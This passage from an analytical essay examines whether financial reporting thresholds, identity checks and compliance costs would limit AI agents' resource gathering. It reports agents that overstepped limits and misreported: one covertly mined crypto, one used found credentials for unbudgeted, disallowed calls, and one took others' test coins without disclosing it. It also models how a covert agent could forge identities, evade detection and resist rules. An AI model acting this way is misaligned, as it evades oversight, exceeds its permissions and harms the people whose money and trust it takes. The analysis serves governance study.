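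Switching off the agent may also leave some of its work running. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and send money by itself, and in most cases nobody can delete it. In an example from Marino and Juels, an agent told to increase its crypto holdings sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The scheme could keep taking victims' money after someone shut down the agent.

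### Acting against a principal, or without one

An agent that turns against its principal can keep using the principal's accounts. The bank and the cloud provider still see the customer they checked years ago, so they don't run a new identity check. The agent also benefits from the principal's clean record.

An agent with no principal would find it much harder to get started. In 2024 the research organisation METR set out a threat model in which AI copies itself and operates outside human control. Such an agent would need money and servers, but it would have no identity of its own to show a bank. It would have to forge one, persuade or pay a person to open an account, or do without a bank.

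AI may be making forgery easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 study by the Financial Action Task Force, warns that anyone with a smartphone can now produce a convincing fake video or voice within minutes. In one country, criminals combined details from stolen documents with their own to create "hybrid" identities, then used these to get past facial recognition and open bank accounts.

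The study also describes hypothetical ways criminals could use agents. In one scenario, agents move small sums through a series of accounts at times when detection is least likely. In another, they manage hundreds of accounts in other people's names and launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling. Small transactions alone wouldn't keep such a scheme hidden, because the study's warning signs include several customers using the same device, money going quickly to newly opened accounts, and withdrawals straight after deposits.

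In every scenario, criminals design or direct the agents. FATF's standards require banks to identify the customer and assess the risks of new technology, which would cover an agent with a forged identity as well as a human fraudster. A court can punish the fraudster once caught, but if an agent has nobody behind it, the authorities can only close its accounts, seize its money and look for its servers.

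### The same threshold at different heights

How much a report harms a holder depends on what the holder has to hide. An open holder can let the authorities know who it is and what it's doing, but discovery would end a covert holder's undertaking. An agent with a principal may be either kind, since the person behind a wallet may declare every gain to the tax office or may be a thief.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a covert agent has no principal, holds $1,000 in crypto and expects its undertaking to earn $50,000 in total. It wants a bank account. A forged identity costs $500, and there is a 10% chance that the bank sees through it and the agent loses everything it expected to earn. The expected cost of the first account is

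$500 + 0.10 × $50,000 = $5,500.

That is more than five times what the agent holds. Now suppose the agent gets the account and later finds someone to deposit $11,000 in cash. If there is a 3% chance that an investigator reads the bank's report and discovers that the identity is false, the report costs the agent an expected $1,500. The 3% is close to the share of cash reports that agencies open in a year, though opening a report doesn't usually produce a result.

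| Step | Cost to an honest business | Expected cost to the covert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the first account | A few minutes | $5,500 |
| First cash report | About $3.40, which falls on the bank | $1,500 |

For this agent, the largest step comes when it opens its first account, with hardly any money, not at $10,000. Staying in crypto is better for it if the account would add less than $5,500 to its earnings. This result depends on the 10% failure rate for forged documents. At 1%, the first account would cost $1,000 and the cash report would be the larger step.

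The covert agent's step cost also grows with what it stands to lose. If the undertaking were worth $500,000, the same cash report would cost it an expected $15,000, while a report on a legitimate business would cost that business no more than before. Regulators who raise a threshold to save banks paperwork therefore help covert customers much more than honest ones.

Aggregation has the same uneven effect. If a bank works out that two accounts have the same holder, an honest holder has one more form to fill in, but a covert agent may lose both accounts and the false identities it used to open them.

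### Identifying the agent as well as its owner

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks tell a bank who owns an account but not which program is using it. In an IMF note, Davidovic and Tourpe discuss a move to "know your agent" requirements, under which each financial agent would have a verifiable identity linked to a legal entity. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* says the note calls on regulators to make this change, but Davidovic and Tourpe only ask regulators to consider what it would involve. They describe the note as a survey of developments that doesn't prescribe policy, and its views aren't necessarily those of the IMF.

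According to Davidovic and Tourpe, Visa and Mastercard are building systems that register agents and give them cryptographic signatures, so that payment networks can tell them from malicious bots. Registration is a small burden for an honest agent and could prevent a blocked payment.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a fuller identity with four parts. For the laundry agent, it would work roughly like this:

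- A digital fingerprint of the model's code and structure would show which model the agent is meant to run.
- A record of its usual behaviour would reveal if someone had secretly replaced the model.
- A private key would let the agent prove that a message came from it.
- A signed delegation from its owner would state what it may do, how much it may spend and when its authority ends.

The delegation matters most for thresholds. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy a model and register new identifiers at almost no cost. The first three parts therefore can't stop one person from creating a thousand valid agents, but the delegation would connect all thousand to that person. If every bank, exchange and cloud provider required a delegation, an agent without a principal would have its holdings capped at zero instead of facing an expensive step.

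That cap would be only as reliable as the check on the human. An agent that can forge an identity to open a bank account might use the same identity to sign its own delegation. Agents could also avoid the requirement by dealing only with wallets and suppliers that don't impose it. The scheme would help most when an agent has a real owner who wants to deny responsibility, because the signed delegation would be evidence against the owner.

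### What exposed agents that took resources

Several AI agents have taken resources that nobody offered them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that while the team was training its ROME model, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations, and some came from attempts to reach the company's internal network.

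The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals. When the researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that each burst came while the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, neither of which was part of its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded with tighter restrictions.

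The firewall reacted to the kind of traffic, and the researchers found the cause in their logs. No size threshold was involved. The processors were already assigned to the team, so a chip count would have been the same with or without the mining.

*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case, in a testing environment where one AI agent tries to improve another AI system on a budget of $500. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched its settings soon after starting and found the password-like credentials used to pay for its own thinking. It used them to send requests to about 14 models, checking its balance before and after each one. The balance didn't change, which confirmed that the requests weren't counting against its budget. The credentials also gave it access to models that the experiment's rules didn't allow.

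The agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, by the time the researchers stopped the run. That is roughly 1/8,000 of its budget, and the budget system didn't register it. The researchers found out because a second AI agent was reading everything the first one did and reported the requests.

The third case took much longer to come to light. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI asked a research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and install it on Sepolia, a test network whose coins have no real value. Installation required a small fee in those coins, but OpenAI hadn't provided any. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model failed to get free coins and then turned to other wallets. It tried recovery phrases that developers had made public, checked 362 addresses and found one with enough to cover the fee.

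Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* adds that the model judged the coins abandoned and worthless, and that it didn't mention the wallet when it reported on its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* reports that OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, on September 25, while reviewing the activity of older models. OpenAI now monitors traffic during such tests and alerts its security staff if a model reaches the live internet.

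The amounts in the second and third cases were tiny. The developers caught a six-cent breach during the run because something was reading the agent's every step, but they missed the wallet for three months because nobody looked. In all three cases, the developer controlled the environment and had kept detailed logs. An agent on servers it rented itself would leave fewer records, and the evidence can't include cases that nobody noticed.

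The cases also give only partial support to the idea that agents gather as much as they can. OpenAI's model looked for enough to pay a fee, which fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument that resources are useful for many goals, but it showed no sign of seeking more. In the RSIGym runs that followed the rules, Meng and colleagues' six models used between 6.5% and 83.3% of what they were allowed. ROME's mining comes closest to gathering resources for their own sake, since no task required it. *Let It Flow* describes it as a side effect of training by trial and error.

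### Whether copies count as one holder or many

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. If each copy works for someone, the number of principals matters under existing law, not the number of copies. A thousand copies that work for one company are one customer at its bank, so a payment by any of them counts as the company's. If a thousand unrelated businesses each rent a copy, there are a thousand customers, even if every copy would make the same decision at the same time.

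Regulators might have reason to look at those thousand laundries together. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that agents built on similar models could all send payments at the same moment, which would strain the payment system. This would not trigger any of the thresholds for money, because each laundry's payments could be small and normal.

It is much less clear how to count copies that have no principal. Suppose a thousand copies of one model each control a wallet with $9,000. Together they hold $9 million, but a blockchain shows only a thousand addresses. Ramil and colleagues note that there is no reliable way to tell apart thousands of agents with the same structure, and warn of "Sybil swarms", in which one attacker poses as many independent agents.

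Any rule for adding the copies together would need a test for when they are one holder. If the test counted everything that runs the same model as one holder, it would combine the thousand unrelated laundries. If it counted each private key separately, a single agent could become a thousand holders by creating more keys. A better test might resemble the one US banks use for businesses with a common owner, which looks for shared staff and for one company paying another's bills. Copies that regularly paid for each other's servers would count together. Payments on most blockchains are public, so investigators could sometimes see these links, unless the copies used a mixer.

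Even this test would leave hard cases. Two copies start out identical, but they may stop cooperating once they have different tasks and memories, or once someone has trained one of them further. If one copy steals and another has only received an ordinary payment from it, a court would have to decide whether it could also seize the second copy's money. If courts held all copies that shared money liable for what one did, each might do better to keep its own funds, though it would then have to pay for its own servers and backups.

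## Whether steps make security costs outgrow holdings

An agent that gathers money or computing power has to pay for compliance, exposure, protection and concealment, which together make up its security costs. The argument that these costs can make growth a mistake has three premises:

1. More resources give an agent more options.
2. Thresholds add costs as its holdings grow.
3. Those costs can exceed what the extra resources are worth to the agent.

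If all three are true, holding more is not always better. A single threshold is enough to prove that, because a holder slightly above it is worse off than one that stopped just below it. But for there to be a size an agent should never exceed, costs would have to keep rising faster than the value of the holdings, one threshold after another.

### Why free options can't make an agent worse off

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the value of extra options mathematically. They compare two sets of plans, where the larger set contains every plan in the smaller one. If the old plans keep their value and cost nothing extra, then

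best value attainable with the larger set ≥ best value attainable with the smaller set.

This holds because the agent can always ignore the new plans. An agent with $110,000 could do whatever it would have done with $100,000 and leave the other $10,000 alone. The two sides may be equal, in which case the extra money is worth nothing. A real AI system might also use its new options badly.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that acquiring resources can take time, change the agent's surroundings or provoke responses that reduce the benefit. A scrutiny threshold is one such response. If the threshold is $100,000, the agent with $110,000 can still carry out its old plan, but it must also pay for a licence or accept a report.

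Sometimes the agent can end the added cost by giving the surplus away. If a yearly cost ends as soon as holdings fall below the threshold, an agent that receives an unwanted $10,000 can donate it and be no worse off than before.

### Costs that remain after the money has gone

Giving money away does not withdraw a report that a bank has already filed about it. If the coin laundries' bank reports an $11,000 deposit and the laundries donate the whole amount to charity the next day, FinCEN still has the report. GAO's figures show that investigators may open a report years after a bank files it.

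The lasting record hardly matters to an honest laundry, but it could be expensive for an agent that depends on staying unnoticed. Suppose the report creates a 1% chance each year that someone discovers the agent, that discovery would cost it $50,000, and that it plans to operate for another five years. The chance of discovery over that time is

1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%,

so the expected loss is about $2,450, whether the agent keeps the $11,000 or not. It has lost the option of being both small and unknown.

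The agent could avoid this loss by refusing the money, but it may not get the chance, because a customer can pay without warning and a coin in the agent's wallet can rise in price overnight. Holding back part of the cash takings to avoid a report is a crime.

### How far power is useful by default

Philosophers disagree about how much follows from the usefulness of resources, even without thresholds. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney represents ignorance about what an agent wants by giving it goals at random, without favouring any outcome.

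Suppose one position offers every lottery available in another, plus some others. Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the first widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing power might widen the range in this way because it helps with almost any goal, though he admits that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

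The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that results like these can be true almost by definition, since gaining an ability without giving anything up is never a disadvantage. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can then predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with five possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 25% chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/7 (43%), leaving a 1/7 chance of each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should prefer the first position, where it can avoid the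 disaster for certain instead of with a 6/7 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should prefer the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 43% instead of 25%.

Scrutiny thresholds create similar choices, because a holder above a threshold can buy more but may no longer be able to stay unnoticed. An agent that needs a large data centre and one that needs secrecy could reasonably disagree about which side of the threshold is better. Tarsney makes a related point about a world with many powerful actors, where pursuing power is risky and can rule out a quiet, private life. He thinks the general usefulness of power may be little help in predicting how an agent in such a world will behave.

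He expects it to be more informative about an agent that could gain nearly absolute power. If the agent values absolute power at 1, failure at 0 and its present prospects at 0.5, it should accept up to a 50% chance of failure. If it values its present prospects at 0.9, it should accept no more than a 10% chance. A few thousand dollars in compliance costs would hardly affect either decision.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that resources can help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue them whatever the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, which Omohundro's chess robot does not. Thorstad argues that only a separate and much stronger argument could show that AI agents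 would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which they use to argue that most goals favour avoiding shutdown because it closes off options. Their model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can't leave either. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland, although the agent is just as harmless there as it would be after shutdown. Results that count options therefore depend on how finely a model divides them. Crossing a scrutiny threshold would seem to lose an agent almost no options if the model treats "unnoticed" as one state, but many if it lists hundreds of things an unnoticed agent could do.

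Thorstad's evidence about language models is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answers in conversation may not predict its actions during a long task. OpenAI's research model took someone else's test coins during a task. However, it showed no sign of seeking more than the fee, which fits Thorstad's doubt that the usefulness of resources leads to unlimited acquisition.

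### Thresholds at every power of ten

For an agent that does want to grow, the next question is how quickly its costs add up. Imagine a law with thresholds at $100,000, $1 million, $10 million and every further power of ten. Passing each one adds a yearly cost that continues at all larger sizes. If the cost at $100,000 is S and each later step is r times the one before, then an agent that has passed m thresholds pays

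S × (1 + r + r<sup>2</sup> + … + r<sup>m−1</sup>).

The table takes S as $2,000 and compares three values of r. The percentages give the total yearly cost as a share of holdings.

| Amount held | Equal steps (r = 1) | Steps of 2% of each threshold (r = 10) | Each step 100 times the last (r = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above $100,000 | $2,000 (2%) | $2,000 (2%) | $2,000 (2%) |
| Just above $1 million | $4,000 (0.4%) | $22,000 (2.2%) | $202,000 (20%) |
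| Exactly $10 million | $4,000 (0.04%) | $22,000 (0.22%) | $202,000 (2%) |
| Just above $10 million | $6,000 (0.06%) | $222,000 (2.2%) | $20.2 million (202%) |
| Exactly $100 million | $6,000 (0.006%) | $222,000 (0.22%) | $20.2 million (20%) |

With equal steps, the total security cost grows logarithmically with holdings, because the agent adds another $2,000 a year only when its holdings grow tenfold. Just above $1 billion, it pays $10,000 a year, or 0.001% of its holdings. If holdings earn 10% a year, the dominated range is always $20,000 wide, which is 20% of the $100,000 threshold but only 0.2% of the $10 million threshold.

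When every step is 2% of its threshold, costs keep pace with holdings. Once the agent has passed a few thresholds, its average cost jumps to about 2.2% of its holdings at each new threshold and falls to about 0.22% by the next. Each dominated range is now a fifth of its threshold, so one runs from $1 million to $1.2 million and the next from $10 million to $12 million. An agent that can keep earning 10% should continue to grow.

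The agent may still stop if it runs out of good uses for its money. Suppose it holds $100 million, and further dollars would earn only 0.2% a year. Crossing the threshold costs $2 million a year, but the next $900 million would earn only $1.8 million. At $1 billion, the agent would face another step of $20 million. It should stay at $100 million, even though its costs never outgrow its holdings. The agent should therefore compare the costs with the value of holding more, which can grow more slowly than the holdings.

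Security costs outgrow holdings whenever r is greater than 10. If each step is 100 times the last, an agent that earns 10% a year on exactly $10 million makes $1 million and pays $202,000. With $100 million, it would make $10 million and pay $20.2 million, and further growth would only increase the loss, so it should never hold more than $10 million. But if each step were 20 times the last, the best size would be $100 billion, so costs can outgrow holdings and still stop only the very largest holders from growing.

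### Costs for every transaction, and caps

Some costs recur with each transaction. Under FinCEN's $1,000 order, for example, a cheque casher with ten times as many similar customers files ten times as many reports. The cost grows in proportion to the business, so it doesn't stop the business from growing, but it doesn't become negligible either.

The same pattern can be much more harmful to an agent that has to stay hidden. Suppose each $10,000 the agent adds to its holdings comes with one report, and each report has an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the agent, which would then lose everything.

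| Reports | Holdings | Chance of discovery | Expected loss | Expected amount kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $99,000 |
| 100 | $1 million | 9.5% | $95,000 | $905,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 63% | $6.3 million | $3.7 million |
| 2,000 | $20 million | 86% | $17.3 million | $2.7 million |

When the agent's holdings grow from $100,000 to $1 million, its expected loss rises by a factor of about 95, because both the chance of discovery and the amount at risk increase. The agent should stop at about 1,000 reports. Each further report puts more money at risk, even though none of the steps gets larger.

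This result depends on each report having an independent chance of exposing the agent, but an investigator who searches for a name may find all the reports at once. If the chance of discovery were 5% regardless of the number of reports, the agent would expect to lose 5% of its holdings at any size, and it could keep growing. The truth is probably somewhere between these two assumptions.

A cap stops a law-abiding holder from growing further, however profitable that growth would be. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts a cap on the size of banks with capital requirements that rise with size, which make larger banks fund a larger share of their business with shareholders' money instead of debt. The blog quotes the economist Jeremy Stein, who compared such requirements to a progressive tax on size.

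### Which pattern the real rules resemble

Most of the rules on money and computing power cost honest holders no more than equal steps would. A bank fills in the same form for $110,000 in cash as for $11,000. A developer that publishes a safety report does not have to write ten times as much when its model takes ten times the computation. Some penalties for breaking the rules do grow with the holder's turnover or balance, such as the EU's fines of up to 3% of turnover and the US penalty of up to half of an undeclared foreign balance.

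Real rules also have a highest threshold. The US cash-reporting rule has none above $10,000, and California's AI law has none above $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, would have none above $5 billion in revenue. After an agent passes the last threshold, any fixed cost shrinks as a share of its holdings as those holdings grow.

In US banking, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 tightened regulation in steps, first for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and again for those with more than $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, inferred the cost of this regulation from how many banks kept their assets just below these thresholds. They found no similar clustering before the Act, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules began.

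They estimate that the step at $10 billion cost as much as a 0.41% tax on a bank's yearly profits, and the step at $50 billion another 0.11%. If a bank earns $1.60 in profit for every $100 of assets, as they report, it would pay about $660,000 a year just above $10 billion and about $4.2 million just above $50 billion. Costs therefore rose more than sixfold while assets rose fivefold. But the total was only about half a percent of profits, far too little to stop a bank with good opportunities from growing. Because they assume that the cost stays a constant share of profits between thresholds, their estimates can't show whether the burden becomes lighter for the very largest banks.

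### Compliance costs peak in medium-sized firms

The broadest evidence on size comes from US payrolls. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) rated 19,636 work tasks by whether they involved complying with regulation. They combined these ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's payroll spent on compliance. The average was 1.34% under their narrowest definition and 3.33% under a broader definition with tax work included.

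By the narrow definition, compliance took about 1.1% of wages in the smallest firms and 1.67% in firms with around 500 employees. Above that size the share fell, and it was about 18% higher in the middle than in the largest firms, which puts the largest at roughly 1.4%. If everyone earns the same wage, these shares imply the following amounts of work:

| Employees | Share of wages | Equivalent in full-time salaries |
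|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.02 |
| 500 | 1.67% | 8 |
| 5,000 | 1.4% | 70 |

As the firm grows from 2 employees to 500, its headcount rises 250-fold and its compliance cost about 380-fold. From 500 to 5,000, headcount rises tenfold and the cost only about 8.5-fold, so the cost grows faster than the firm over the first range and more slowly over the second.

Trebbi and colleagues found that the rise came mainly from rules that exempt small firms. They compared firms' spending with changes in the paperwork and staffing of twelve federal agencies to separate tasks that respond to new requirements from those that respond to enforcement. Tasks that respond to new requirements accounted for about 97% of the difference between the smallest firms and those with about 500 employees. The researchers found no sign that regulators' greater attention to larger firms explained much of the difference.

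Larger firms seem to save money by using specialists. Specialists did nearly three times as large a share of compliance work in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. The share of payroll spent on compliance rose with firm size and then fell, a pattern that was clear in finance and retail but less clear in manufacturing and utilities. In 14 million job advertisements, medium-sized firms also asked for more compliance skills than small or large firms did for the same occupation.

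The measure leaves out fees for outside lawyers and accountants, some equipment and buildings, and profits that firms give up because of regulation. A firm that stays small to avoid a rule may therefore appear to have low compliance costs even though it has given up large profits. The data also don't cover the danger of exposure, which could matter most to a holder with something to hide.

### What carries over to AI agents

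The savings from specialisation probably carry over to AI agents, which may reach them sooner. A small firm can't afford a full-time export lawyer, but an agent can read the export rules whenever it needs to, at little extra cost. If it does this reliably, compliance may start to shrink as a share of spending at a size much smaller than 500 employees. The principal would still have to supply identity documents, answer the bank's questions and wait for licences.

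The peak at 500 employees doesn't carry over to companies that rely on AI agents, because they may employ very few people. Suppose two people and their agents manage $100 million. Rules that begin at 50 employees, like those in France, wouldn't apply to their company, although it might be richer than many firms that employ hundreds. Its compliance costs could be a large share of its payroll but a negligible share of its holdings. If more companies worked this way, legislators might replace employee thresholds with ones for assets, revenue or computing power.

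### Leaping past a step

A step doesn't always keep holders small. Gregory Lyons, a bank lawyer, told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that "you'd rather leap across than crawl across" a threshold. A bank that has just passed $250 billion in assets takes on the extra regulatory burden before it has enough business to justify the cost. A merger can take a bank well past a threshold at once. For example, a $90 billion bank and an $80 billion bank could combine into a $170 billion bank, well above the $100 billion threshold.

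The same incentive can lead agents to pool their holdings, so a rule meant to spare small holders can create a large one. Suppose two agents could each use $115,000 productively and face the $2,000 step at $100,000. Separately, each should stop at $100,000 and earn $10,000 a year. Together they could hold $230,000, pay the step cost once and earn $21,000 a year, which is $1,000 more than their combined earnings when separate.

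Merging isn't always worthwhile. Two agents with $90,000 each and no room to grow would lose $2,000 a year by combining, unless merging made their money more productive. Banks also need regulators' approval to merge, and Advisor Perspectives reports that some waited more than a year for it. An agent could borrow money or rent more chips much faster, but a sudden increase can trigger a bank's fraud checks, so a covert agent may still prefer to grow slowly.

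### Seeking influence over the rule

A holder can try to change the rule instead of paying a step cost. If all steps are equal, removing one saves each holder above it only $2,000 a year. If each step is 2% of its threshold, removing the step at $1 billion saves each holder above it $20 million a year. Steps that grow with holdings therefore slow large agents more, but they also give the richest agents the most reason to oppose them.

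Banks usually estimate their own regulatory costs to be much higher than Alvero and colleagues do, and the researchers think banks may exaggerate to win relief. Congress loosened many of the Dodd–Frank rules in 2018, and the bunching declined. The largest holders may also want to keep a step that hurts their competitors. In a simulation by Alvero and colleagues, the market share of banks above $50 billion grew under Dodd–Frank because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small banks entered.

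An agent working for a cloud company could lawfully help the company comment on the November 2026 chip rule, or it could try bribery or deception. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an agent may have reason to resist a restriction if its objective doesn't allow for authorised human intervention, while a different objective could favour cooperation. Resistance therefore depends on how developers design the agent and how much the restriction costs.

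Influence can also make it worthwhile for an agent to grow past the point where it would otherwise stop. When each step is 100 times the last, the agent does best at $10 million, where it gains $798,000 a year. If it jumps to $100 million, it loses $10.2 million a year, so one year there leaves it $11 million worse off than if it had stayed. If it can then get the whole set of rules repealed, it gains $10 million a year and recovers the $11 million in about 14 months. If the repeal fails, it has to shrink again and can't recover the $11 million.
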